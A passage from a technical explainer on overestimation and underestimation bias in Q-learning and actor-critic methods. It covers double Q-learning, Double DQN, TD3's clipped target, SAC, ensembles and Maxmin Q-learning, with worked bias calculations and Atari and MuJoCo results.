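2. Choose an action a using both tables. In his experiments, van Hasselt averaged the two tables and applied ε-greedy exploration to the average.
3. Take the action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
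4. Decide at random which table to update.
5. To update Q_A, find a* = argmax_a′ Q_A(s′,a′), then set Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a) ].
6. To update Q_B, find b* = argmax_a′ Q_B(s′,a′), then set Q_B(s,a) ← Q_B(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_A(s′,b*) − Q_B(s,a) ].
7. Move to s′ and return to step 2.

The table being updated selects the next action, and the other table supplies that action's value. Each transition updates only one table, so the two learn from different samples of the same task.

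The tables are fully independent only in states where every action ends the episode. In earlier states, each table's targets contain values from the other, so the experience used to update Q_A also affects Q_B. The proof for the double estimator therefore does not apply exactly to a whole value function.

Both tables still converge to the optimal values q* under conditions close to those for Q-learning. The task must have finitely many states and actions, γ must be below 1, and the rewards must have finite variance. The learner must keep trying every action in every state and updating both tables. For each state and action, the step sizes must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

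To prove convergence, Van Hasselt rewrites the target for Q_A as the ordinary Q-learning target plus γ [ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s′,a*) ]. He then shows that the expected difference between the tables shrinks towards zero, so the extra term disappears and leaves ordinary Q-learning, which converges.

A decade later, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning*, gave the first bound on how long this takes. With a step size of 1/t^ω at update t, where ω is between 0 and 1, their bound on the number of updates that bring every estimate within δ of q* grows roughly as

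( 1 / ((1−γ)⁶ δ²) )^(1/ω) + ( 1/(1−γ) )^(1/(1−ω))

if we ignore logarithms. For very accurate estimates, the dependence on δ is of the same order as for Q-learning. For rough estimates, the dependence on 1−γ is slightly worse, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's more cautious progress. Their result covers only tables.

### Roulette and a small grid

In van Hasselt's roulette example, a player can place any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of $0. Walking away is the best decision. After every bet, the player faces the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.95, and each trial updates all 171 actions.

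After 100,000 trials with a step size of 1/n on the nth update, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, they were still between $9.58 and $9.64. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and did not noticeably underestimate them. It could hardly have underestimated them by much, because choosing a bet instead of walking away costs only about 5 cents.

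Q-learning recovers slowly here because the player's next state is always the same. If every bet is overvalued by the same amount, the maximum carries 95% of that excess into each new target, so the nth update with step size 1/n removes only 0.05/n of it. Going from 100,000 trials to a million would remove about 11% of the remaining excess. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, the same trials would remove about 77%, which is why the second step size helped Q-learning so much.

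The other test was a small grid in which every step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. Any action at the goal gave 5 and ended the episode. The shortest route takes five actions, so the best possible average is 0.2 per step. Double Q-learning earned far more than Q-learning over 10,000 steps, although its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to the correct value of 0.36. Its errors harmed its choice of actions much less than Q-learning's did.

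### The two-state example

Sutton and Barto's textbook has a simpler example that many later papers reuse. An episode starts in state A. Going right ends it with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where every action ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1. *Smoothed Q-learning* (2023) gives B eight actions and normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1. With γ = 1, going left has an expected return of −0.1, so going right is better.

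Suppose the learner has tried the actions in B a few times, and two of them look best:

| Action in B | Q_A | Q_B | Average of Q_A and Q_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| Action 6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| The other six | below −0.1 | below −0.2 | below 0 |

If each table averages the same number of rewards, a Q-learner that used all the rewards would have the estimates in the last column. Its target for going left is the maximum, 0.30, so left looks better than right. When double Q-learning updates Q_A, Q_A selects action 3 and Q_B values it at −0.2. When it updates Q_B, Q_B selects action 6 and Q_A values it at −0.1. Both targets are negative, so going right looks better.

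The highest of eight standard normal errors averages 1.42, so after N tries of each action in B, the Q-learning target for going left averages −0.1 + 1.42/√N. This average stays positive until the learner has tried every action about 203 times. Double Q-learning's target averages −0.1 from the first try, because all eight actions have the same true value.

In practice Q-learning recovers sooner than this, because a greedy learner keeps retrying the action it overrates. Van Hasselt makes the same point about the grid. But some bias remains with a constant step size.

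With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, the best possible policy still goes left 5% of the time. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020), by Zhu and Rigotti, found that Q-learning went left much more often than right at first and settled about 5 percentage points above the optimal rate. Double Q-learning ended about 1 point above it. Even an estimate that is right on average will sometimes be above 0 by chance, which may explain the remaining 1-point gap.

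Double Q-learning reduces bias but learns more slowly, because each table gets only half the updates. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) proposes doubling the step size to compensate and averaging the two tables at the end. In a larger version of this example, these changes made double Q-learning choose the wrong direction even less often.

### Double DQN's shortcut

DQN already has two sets of parameters, those of the current network, θ, and those of the target network, θ⁻. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the target network as the second estimator, so they did not need to train another one. In their algorithm, Double DQN, the current network selects the next action and the target network values it:

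r + γ Q( s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ) ; θ⁻ )

In DQN, the target network both chooses the action and estimates its value. Van Hasselt and colleagues separated these two steps. They changed nothing else in their main comparison and kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN. They normalised the scores on 49 Atari games so that random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
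|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes of play, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | |
| Up to 5 minutes of play, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | |
| Up to 30 minutes from positions in human games, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Up to 30 minutes from positions in human games, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

These were record results when the paper appeared in 2016. In the five-minute test, the score rose from 70% to 180% in *Asterix* and from 233% to 617% in *Road Runner*. It fell in some other games, including *Centipede* (from 63% to 21%) and *Atlantis* (from 452% to 321%).

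The means can be misleading because a few games can dominate them. In *Double Dunk*, only 3.1 points separate random play (−18.6) from the human (−15.5), so a gain of less than 12 points raised the normalised score from 17% to 397%. The medians do not have this problem, and they also rose.

The tuned version kept the target network fixed for three times as long, explored less, and used a simpler output layer, so its extra gains did not come only from lower overestimation.

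### Why the two estimates stay correlated

The longer interval was meant to make the two networks more different. Right after each copy they are identical, and Double DQN's target is the same as Q-learning's. They then become more different as the current network trains, until the next copy. Any error that lasts longer than the interval between copies is in both networks, so the target network repeats the error instead of correcting it.

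Suppose that all actions have equal true values, that the selecting and valuing errors for each action are normal with the same spread and have correlation ρ, and that errors for different actions are independent. The valuing error is then ρ times the selecting error plus an independent part that averages 0, so the bias is ρ times the bias of the ordinary maximum. With ten actions and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary maximum is too high by 1.54 on average. Valuing the chosen action with a separate estimate reduces this bias to 1.39 if ρ = 0.9, and to 0 only if ρ = 0.

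In tests on 57 Atari games, Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimated values in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where their agents earned no reward.

### Deep Double Q-learning

To weaken this correlation, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions, as van Hasselt's original algorithm does. Each has its own target copy, with parameters θ₁⁻ and θ₂⁻. The target for the first value function is

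r + γ Q( s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ₁⁻) ; θ₂⁻ )

and the target for the other swaps the two sets of parameters. Both value functions draw their own random batches from one replay buffer and train at the same time. In the main version of this algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, they share every layer of the network except the last. The agent acts on the average of the two.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran this version and Double DQN five times on each of the 57 games. Deep Double Q-learning played better on 47 games and overestimated less on 42. Its interquartile mean score was 31% higher. This measure averages the middle half of all the runs, which limits the influence of games like *Double Dunk*.

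It still overestimated, however, and sharing layers was a large part of the reason. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested versions that shared fewer layers:

| What the two value functions share | Score compared with Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| All layers but the last | 31% higher | Usually positive |
| Only the image-processing layers | 32% higher | Smaller, often negative |
| Nothing | 23% higher | Smallest or most negative, often negative |

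The version with separate networks is closest to the original double Q-learning and has the same tendency to underestimate. It also had the lowest score of the three. Shared layers make the two value functions' errors more alike, but they let each function use image features learned in training the other.

Separating the training data had a similar effect. When two value functions share one buffer, they eventually train on many of the same transitions. On 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues instead put each new transition at random into one of two half-size buffers, one for each value function. Overestimation fell substantially, but scores dropped slightly with shared layers and sharply with separate networks, probably because each network then had to generalise from less data.

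Deep Double Q-learning also updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, but two further tests make it unlikely that this explains the results. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled Deep Double Q-learning's update frequency to match, it still overestimated less than Double DQN, although it played worse than before. Halving Double DQN's update frequency did not improve its scores. They conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve performance, because the same changes also affect how well the networks learn.

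### When underestimation becomes a trap

An estimate that is slightly too low can also keep a learner from discovering a better policy. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show this with a two-state example in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*. In state 0, staying earns 1.1 and returns to state 0, while leaving earns 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, both actions earn 1 and return to state 1. With γ = 0.99, staying in state 0 forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100.

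One model of double Q-learning adds independent errors, spread evenly between −1 and 1, to every estimate after each update. It selects an action with one set of estimates and values that action with another. Since both actions in state 1 are equally good, the estimated value of state 1 settles at the correct average of 100.

Suppose the estimate for state 0 is 100 + x. The target for staying then exceeds the target for leaving by d = 0.1 + 0.99x. If d is between 0 and 2, the noisy estimates rank staying first with probability

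p = 1 − (2 − d)²/8

If d is 2 or more, the noise can't reverse the order, and p = 1. The new estimate for state 0 averages 100 + pd, so it stays the same on average when x = pd. This equation has three solutions:

| Estimate for state 0 | Probability of ranking staying first |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

Only 110 is optimal. At 100.162, staying looks better by 0.26, which is far less than the noise, so the learner often selects the wrong action. These errors keep the estimate for state 0 so low that the advantage of staying can't grow.

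The solution at 101.159 is unstable. On average, estimates below it move towards 100.162 and estimates above it move towards 110. If every estimate starts at 0, the difference between the two states follows the same equation from x = 0, so the learner moves towards 100.162.

Lucky errors can carry it past the tipping point, but this may take a long time. Ren and colleagues simulated the example 1,000 times with normally distributed errors and a step size of 0.01. After 200,000 updates, nearly a third of the runs had still not found the optimal solution.

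Ordinary Q-learning does no better in this example. The equal actions in state 1 give the maximum an excess of 1/3 at every update, which accumulates to 33.3. State 1 is therefore valued at 133.3, well above the 110 that staying in state 0 earns. The same calculation for state 0 then has only one solution, in which the learner ranks staying first about 60% of the time. Double Q-learning can get stuck, but the right answer is one of its stable points.

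Ren and colleagues propose putting a lower bound on the target. They build a simplified table of the task from the replay buffer, merging only states that look the same on the screen. They then calculate the best policy within that table, using only actions that appear in the data, and use whichever is higher, the usual target or the one from the table. In the two-state example, a lower bound of 100.5 for state 0 was enough to get the learner unstuck. A bound of 100 also seemed to work, because cutting off the negative errors but not the positive ones pushes the estimate up.

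On a set of Atari games, adding the floor to Double DQN made it learn faster and reach higher scores. The table alone did not outperform the deep Q-learning methods, so the gain came from the combination. The floor can also cause overestimation, because taking the higher of two targets passes on any value in the table that is too high. Merging states that only look alike can produce such values.

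### Estimators between the extremes

Several methods aim for an estimate between the maximum and the double estimator. Weighted double Q-learning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, mixes the two:

β Q_A(s′,a*) + (1 − β) Q_B(s′,a*)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary maximum of Q_A, and with β = 0 it is double Q-learning. Choosing β is difficult because the weight that removes the bias depends on the gap between the options. In the earlier example with two options and split data, that weight is 0 when the options are tied, 0.44 for a gap of 1 and 0.66 for a gap of 2. The right weight cannot be set without knowing the gap, which differs from state to state. Döring and colleagues therefore adapt the weight using predicted distributions of returns.

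Self-correcting Q-learning has a different parameter, also called β, and larger values of it lower the estimate. The deep version uses the target network instead of training a second value function. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* reports that, in the two-state example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, results are between those of Q-learning and double Q-learning for β = 1, similar to double Q-learning for β = 2, and almost free of bias for β = 4. A setting that works in one small task may not suit another, for the same reason as with the weighted estimator.

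*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) instead averages the highest estimate with those that a statistical test does not find significantly lower. Suppose two actions have estimates of 0.3 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.2. If the true values were equal, a difference of at least 0.3 in this direction would occur about 14% of the time. At a significance level of 10%, the difference is not significant, so the method averages the two estimates and gets 0.15. At 20%, it is significant, so the method uses only the 0.3.

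A significance level of 50% gives the ordinary maximum, because any lower estimate counts as significantly lower. Lower levels include more actions in the average, which reduces the estimate. In the textbook example, Q-learning still went left nearly twice as often as it should after 500 episodes, while Waltz and Okhrin's method was close to optimal at levels of 10% and below. All the actions in state B have the same true value, so averaging them does no harm there. If some were much worse but the learner had too little data to tell, the average would be too low.

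## Taking the lower of two critics

Double DQN reduces overestimation only as far as the current network and the target network disagree. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the same shortcut in an actor-critic algorithm, letting the current actor choose the next action and the target critic value it:

r + γ Q′( s′, μ(s′) )

DDPG's target differs only in using the target actor μ′. On Hopper and Walker2d, the new version overestimated about as much as DDPG. The actor changes slowly because each update is a small gradient step, and a target copy with τ = 0.005 lags it by only about 200 updates. The two actors therefore choose almost the same action, and the target critic has most of the errors that the current actor has learned to exploit.

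Fujimoto and colleagues also tried van Hasselt's original design, with two complete pairs of actor and critic. Each pair's target takes the action from its own actor and the value from the other critic:

y₁ = r + γ Q₂′( s′, μ₁(s′) )
y₂ = r + γ Q₁′( s′, μ₂(s′) )

Swapping critics reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. As in double Q-learning, the two sets of estimates are not fully independent, and in some states critic 2's value for actor 1's action is even higher than critic 1's. Critic 1's value is usually too high because actor 1 is trained to maximize it, so using critic 2's value in those states makes the target worse.

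### The clipped target

*Clipped double Q-learning* uses whichever of the two values is lower:

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′,a′), Q₂′(s′,a′) )

Taking the lower of the two estimates treats critic 1's estimate as an approximate upper bound. The target is the ordinary one that critic 1 would give alone, unless critic 2's estimate is lower, in which case the target is reduced.

To save computation, TD3 has only one actor, which trains on critic 1, and both critics learn from the same batches and the same target. They differ only because they start from different random parameters.

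When the critics are tables, the gap between their two estimates shrinks toward zero. Every update with step size α multiplies it by 1 − α, so with α = 0.1, a gap of 10 shrinks to about 0.05 after 50 updates. Fujimoto and colleagues use this to prove that the tabular version converges to q*, because its target becomes the ordinary Q-learning target. But the minimum also stops correcting for lucky rewards, since both tables have learned from the same ones. Neural networks can keep disagreeing, especially about actions that the data cover poorly, and taking the minimum helps only where the networks disagree.

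### The size and sign of the bias

Suppose both critics are right on average and have normal errors e₁ and e₂ with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The lower error is

min(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 − |e₁ − e₂|/2

The first term averages 0. The difference e₁ − e₂ has standard deviation σ√(2(1−ρ)), and the average size of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half of that gives

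E[ min(e₁, e₂) ] = −σ√((1−ρ)/π)

The target is therefore too low by 0.56σ if the critics are independent and by 0.18σ if ρ = 0.9.

This calculation assumes that the choice of action has nothing to do with the critics' errors, but an actor looks for actions that critic 1 overrates. Suppose there are 10 equally good actions, the actor finds critic 1's favourite, and critic 2 is independent. Critic 2's error for that action is then simply an eleventh normal draw. The lower of two numbers is their sum minus the higher, and the higher of these two is the best of 11 draws, so in units of σ the bias is

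E[best of 10] + 0 − E[best of 11] = 1.54 − 1.59 = −0.05

If the critics' errors for each action are correlated, the bias can become positive:

| Correlation between critics | Bias if the choice ignores the errors | Bias for critic 1's favourite of 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56σ | −0.05σ |
| 0.5 | −0.40σ | +0.67σ |
| 0.9 | −0.18σ | +1.28σ |

Critic 1 alone would be too high by 1.54σ, so clipping removes only about a sixth of the overestimation when the critics have a correlation of 0.9. With 10 actions, a correlation of just 0.05 is enough to make the bias positive. Clipping can therefore give values that are too high or too low, depending on how thoroughly the actor exploits critic 1 and how correlated the critics are.

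Bootstrapping then enlarges the error. At γ = 0.99, a bias of −0.18σ in every target accumulates to nearly −18σ.

In practice, taking the lower of two critics usually leads to underestimation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, measured the bias of DDPG and TD3 on four simulated robots. DDPG's estimates were 102 to 428 too high, and TD3's were 23 to 238 too low. Taking the lower estimate may not be the only cause of this reversal, because TD3's policy smoothing also lowers the targets.

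The minimum also penalises states whose values are uncertain. With independent critics, the lower estimate averages 8.3 for a state worth 10 with errors of σ = 3, but 8.7 for a state worth 9 with σ = 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues see this as an advantage because favouring states with reliable estimates makes policy updates safer. The penalty may also discourage the actor from exploring unfamiliar states.

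### What clipping added to TD3

When TD3 appeared in 2018, it scored well above the algorithms that Fujimoto and colleagues compared it with. The table gives the highest average return over ten runs of a million steps. The last column gives the best result from four other algorithms (PPO, TRPO, ACKTR and SAC).

| Task | TD3 | DDPG, re-tuned | DDPG, standard version | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
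| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 8,577 | 3,306 | 2,347 |
| Hopper | 3,564 | 1,860 | 2,020 | 2,997 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 | 3,098 | 1,844 | 3,318 |
| Ant | 4,372 | 889 | 1,005 | 1,822 |

On HalfCheetah, most of TD3's lead over standard DDPG came from better settings and network design, which the re-tuned DDPG shares. On two easier pendulum tasks, most algorithms scored similarly, and standard DDPG slightly outperformed TD3 on one of them. The comparison also put SAC at a disadvantage, because it used an early version without clipping and trained it once per time step instead of four times.

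To isolate the effect of clipping, Fujimoto and colleagues removed it from TD3, replaced it with the two earlier fixes, and added it alone to the re-tuned DDPG. These are average returns at the end of training:

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN's shortcut instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
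| Two actor-critic pairs instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Re-tuned DDPG with clipping | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

Without clipping, TD3's return fell by 80% on Ant and by over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, TD3 did slightly better without clipping, and adding only clipping to DDPG reduced its return by almost a quarter.

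Hwang and Hong (2025) later found the same pattern in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* when they gave DDPG a second critic and the clipped target. Its average return over five tasks rose from 3,433 to 5,193, but its return on HalfCheetah fell from 11,661 to 10,279.

### Soft Actor-Critic

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) also adopted the minimum of two critics. Its algorithm, SAC, could learn to control even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but two made training much faster, especially on the harder tasks. A later version, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), kept the minimum, and *SACn* (2025) starts from a version of SAC with two critics and a target copy of each.

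SAC also trains its actor on the lower of the two estimates, whereas TD3 trains its actor on critic 1 alone. Suppose only critic 1 has the false peak at a = 1 and values that action at 0.5, while critic 2 correctly values it at −1. Both algorithms then pass the correct −1 to earlier states. But TD3's actor can still get stuck on critic 1's peak, while SAC's actor follows the lower estimate, which lacks the false peak, and moves to the best action, a = 0.

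The disadvantage is that SAC uses the same pair of estimates to choose actions and to value them. If an actor picks whichever of 10 equally good actions has the highest lower estimate, that estimate is too high by 0.67σ on average, even with independent critics, compared with −0.05σ in TD3's arrangement. The real effect is smaller because the entropy bonus stops SAC's actor from always taking the action with the highest estimate.

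### Is underestimation safer?

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable to overestimation. An actor avoids underestimated actions, so their values do not spread to earlier states the way overestimated values do.

This is a good argument about an error in a single action, but clipping also lowers the value of the action that the actor chooses, and the target uses that value directly. Researchers normally measure bias on the actions that the policy takes, so TD3's measured bias would not have been negative on all four robots if underestimates affected only the actions that the policy avoids.

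An underestimate can also last longer than an overestimate, because an actor tests the actions it overrates but not the ones it avoids, as the delivery robot avoids the heavy parcel.

Ren and colleagues, who showed that double Q-learning can get stuck, constructed a similar case for the clipped version. It has three values at which the estimate stays the same on average: 100.491, 101.833 and 101.919. Because of noise, the learner ranks the better action first only 83.1% of the time at the lowest value, but almost always at the other two. The lowest value is only 1.4% below the highest, so a learner stuck there would lose little.

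Such traps can arise because raising one action's value by 1 may raise the expected result of the double or clipped rule by more than 1. The increase counts directly and also makes the right choice more likely. The expected maximum, which ordinary Q-learning uses, never rises by more than 1. Ordinary Q-learning therefore can't have several such resting points in Ren and colleagues' noise model, though they leave the question open. If two sets of values differ by at most x, their expected values after one update differ by at most γx, so repeated updates bring them together.

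Atari experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that underestimation can still be useful for offsetting overestimation. Clipping alone hardly improved Double DQN. But when they added their lower bound on the target, which can cause overestimation, the clipped version outperformed the unclipped one in most games.

*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) replaces the minimum with the average of the two critics and limits how far each update can move the estimates. This removed the underestimation and made the values rise quickly early in training. However, averaging can bring overestimation back. If two independent critics evaluate 10 equally good actions, their average for the action that critic 1 rates highest is too high by an expected 0.77σ.

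*Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2021) instead selects the action with the highest value in the first set of estimates from among the K actions with the highest values in the second set. This makes the selected action less likely to have a very low value in the second set. The method gets closer to the ordinary maximum as K decreases and closer to full clipping as K increases.

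The better choice may depend on the task. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares different biases in two small tasks. An algorithm that learned which bias to use settled on one within the first few iterations and did about as well as the best alternative in both tasks.

### A low estimate from one critic

Hwang and Hong replace the second critic with a network V that learns a deliberately low value for each state. Their target is

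r + γ [ (1−ω) Q′(s′,a′) + ωV(s′) ]

where ω sets the amount of caution. V estimates an *expectile* of the action values in a state, which is a kind of lopsided average. The expectile at level p is the number x that minimises the average squared distance to the values, with weight p on values above x and 1 − p on values below. At p = 0.5 it is the mean. If half the actions have a value of 10 and half a value of 0, it equals 10p.

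Hwang and Hong use p = 0.01, which gives 0.1 in this example. With ω = 0.2, an action with an estimate of 10 then enters the target as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 8.02.

The correction depends on how much values vary across actions, whereas clipping depends on how much two critics disagree about one action. If the critic overrates every action by 5, V is also too high by 5, and the target keeps the whole error. If the critic is exact but the actions differ in value, the target is too low.

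For example, suppose a state has two actions, which earn 1 and 0 and both lead back to that state. With γ = 0.99, the better action is worth 100. If V equals the lowest action value, as Hwang and Hong assume in their convergence proof, then with ω = 0.2 the estimate for the better action settles at 80.2. That action still has the higher estimate, so the error does no harm in this case.

The table gives their average returns over five tasks. The SAC version is called Moderate Actor-Critic.

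| Base algorithm | Lower of two critics | Expectile target | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,193 | 5,855 | 13% |
| TD3 | 5,659 | 5,940 | 5% |
| SAC | 5,431 | 5,717 | 5% |

The gains over TD3 and SAC are small given that they are averages of five training runs, and Hwang and Hong chose ω for each algorithm from their own experiments. Nearly two thirds of the gain over TD3 came from HalfCheetah, where returns are largest, while the return on Humanoid fell from 5,525 to 5,370. Hwang and Hong assessed overestimation on Ant by comparing the algorithms' target values with each other. DDPG's were far higher than the rest, but without actual returns, this comparison can't show which of the other algorithms was the most accurate.

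### Two actors and two critics

A second actor provides a second candidate for the next action in the target. Suppose critic 1 estimates the values of the two actors' actions as 12 and 13, and critic 2 estimates them as 10 and 9. The lower estimates are 10 for the first action and 9 for the second. The DARC algorithm takes a weighted average of these, giving most weight to the higher one. With the weights that Chen, Chen and colleagues use for it, the result is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9.

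Their own methods build on another algorithm, TDDR, which selects the action whose target is closer to the current estimate. If the reward is 0, γ = 0.99 and the lower current estimate is 9.5, the two targets are 9.9 and 8.91, so TDDR selects the first action and uses its value of 10. The three new methods mix in a second value, with weight v on the first:

| Method | First value | Second value | Result for v = 0.5 |
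|---|---|---|---|
| DADC | Lower estimate for the selected action | Lower estimate for the other action | 9.5 |
| DASC | Lower estimate for the selected action | Critic 1's estimate for the other action | 11.5 |
| SASC | Lower estimate for the selected action | Critic 1's estimate for the selected action | 11 |

Reducing v moved the measured bias from underestimation towards overestimation. The next table shows the average return over five runs, with the bias in brackets.

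| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 641 (+428) | 9,958 (+102) | 1,712 (+315) | 2,063 (+391) |
| TD3 | 3,811 (−187) | 10,105 (−238) | 3,197 (−23) | 4,360 (−82) |
| TDDR | 4,129 (−235) | 10,666 (−384) | 3,631 (−35) | 4,733 (−125) |
| DADC | 5,779 (−155) | 11,694 (−168) | 3,691 (−33) | 5,272 (−59) |
| DASC | 5,524 (−139) | 12,137 (−47) | 3,665 (−27) | 5,050 (−73) |
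| SASC | 4,444 (−161) | 11,187 (−245) | 3,660 (−35) | 5,046 (−64) |

DADC scored 15% to 52% higher than TD3. Smaller bias can't be the whole explanation, because TDDR scored higher than TD3 on all four tasks despite underestimating more on each. Two actors also give the agent more varied behaviour to learn from. Chen, Chen and colleagues think this exploration matters most on Ant, where SASC, which mixes two values of the same action, scored well below DADC and DASC.

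They also tuned v separately for each task, which favours the new methods over TD3. On HalfCheetah, the best setting for both DADC and DASC was v = 0. With this setting, DADC uses only the action that the selection rule rejected, and DASC does not take a minimum. The paper describes this as overestimation relative to TD3, but both methods still underestimated the actual returns.

Further versions feed learned features of states and actions to the actors and critics. Adding these features raised DADC's return to 15,570 on HalfCheetah and 6,958 on Ant, but lowered it slightly on Hopper. The target formula stayed the same, so the gains came from the new features and the networks that use them.

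## Critic ensembles and frequent updates

TD3 and SAC use their second critic only to lower the target. A *critic ensemble*, which combines several critics trained on the same task, can also make the estimates less noisy. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the ensemble reduces variance, and taking a minimum over its members reduces overestimation.

The table shows the size of each effect for critics whose errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, the target averages the critics and then takes the highest average among ten equally good actions. The last column gives the average error of the lowest critic for a single action chosen in advance.

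| Critics | Highest of 10 actions after averaging | Lowest estimate for one action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.54 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.09 | −0.56 |
| 5 | +0.69 | −1.16 |
| 10 | +0.49 | −1.54 |

Averaging N critics divides the noise by √N, which shrinks the bias from maximizing over actions but leaves it positive. Taking the minimum over the critics instead can make the bias negative, and each added critic lowers it further.

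Correlated errors weaken both effects. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten critics reduces the excess only from 1.54 to 1.14, and adding more critics can't bring it below 1.09. With the same correlation, the lowest of the ten estimates is too low by 1.09 instead of 1.54.

### Averaging old copies

Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, average without training any extra networks. Their algorithm keeps the last K target networks instead of one and uses the target

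r + γ max_a′ (1/K) Σ_k Q(s′,a′;θ⁻_k)

where θ⁻₁, …, θ⁻_K are the parameters of the stored copies. Computing a target takes K times as many passes through a network as in DQN, but the number of gradient computations, the more expensive part, stays the same.

They tested it on three Atari games. These are average scores over seven runs:

| Game | Random play | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
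| Breakout | 2 | 245 | 382 | 382 | |
| Seaquest | 68 | 3,775 | 5,740 | 9,962 | 10,475 |
| Asterix | 210 | 196 | 6,960 | 8,008 | 8,365 |

In *Asterix*, where van Hasselt and colleagues had seen DQN's value estimates grow extremely large, DQN's final score was below that of random play. Averaging prevented this collapse. Value estimates fell as K rose in all three games. Anschel and colleagues also report less variation between runs, but in *Seaquest* and *Asterix* this is true only relative to the average score. The standard deviation at K = 15 was higher than DQN's in both games.

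An alternative is to train K networks in parallel and average them, which takes K times as much training. Anschel and colleagues calculate that averaging old copies of one network should reduce the variance more. Each copy learned from targets that were themselves averages, so errors from later states pass through several rounds of averaging. With K = 10, averaging parallel networks reduces the variance of an error one step ahead to 10% of its original size, while averaging old copies reduces it to 6.7%.

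This calculation assumes that successive copies have unrelated errors, which is unlikely. By the paper's figures, only 1% of the replay buffer changes between one copy and the next, and each network starts training from the previous one's parameters. In a 20 × 20 grid where the optimal values could be computed exactly, old copies did overestimate much less than parallel networks. The paper does not test the parallel version on Atari because of the computation required.

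### Taking the minimum of the whole ensemble

*Maxmin Q-learning* trains N critics and uses the lowest estimate for each action before taking the maximum:

r + γ max_a′ min_i Q_i(s′,a′)

At each step, the learner chooses an action using the lowest estimate across critics for each action, then updates one randomly chosen critic on a random batch. It therefore makes as many gradient updates as DQN, although each target uses values from all N critics.

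Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extend Thrun and Schwartz's formula to this target. With n equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average bias is

γε(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × n/(n + 1/N)

For N = 1, the bias is γε(n−1)/(n+1), the same as in ordinary Q-learning. As N grows, the bias falls towards −γε. The table shows it as a multiple of γε.

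| Critics | 2 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.67 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

No single number of critics N removes the bias in every state, because the N needed depends on how many actions are nearly tied, which varies by state. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, add that N gives only coarse control because it must be a whole number. They also list Maxmin among the methods whose bias is always positive, which the formula contradicts.

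Lan and colleagues claim that a suitable N gives an unbiased estimate with a lower variance than Q-learning's. Their own results make this a rare combination. If the critics divide the data equally, the variance of the lowest estimate is

12N² / ((N+1)²(N+2))

times that of a single critic trained on everything. This ratio is 1.33 for two critics and falls below 1 only from eight. With eight critics and ten equally good actions, the bias is already well below zero. It reaches zero only if about 158 actions are tied.

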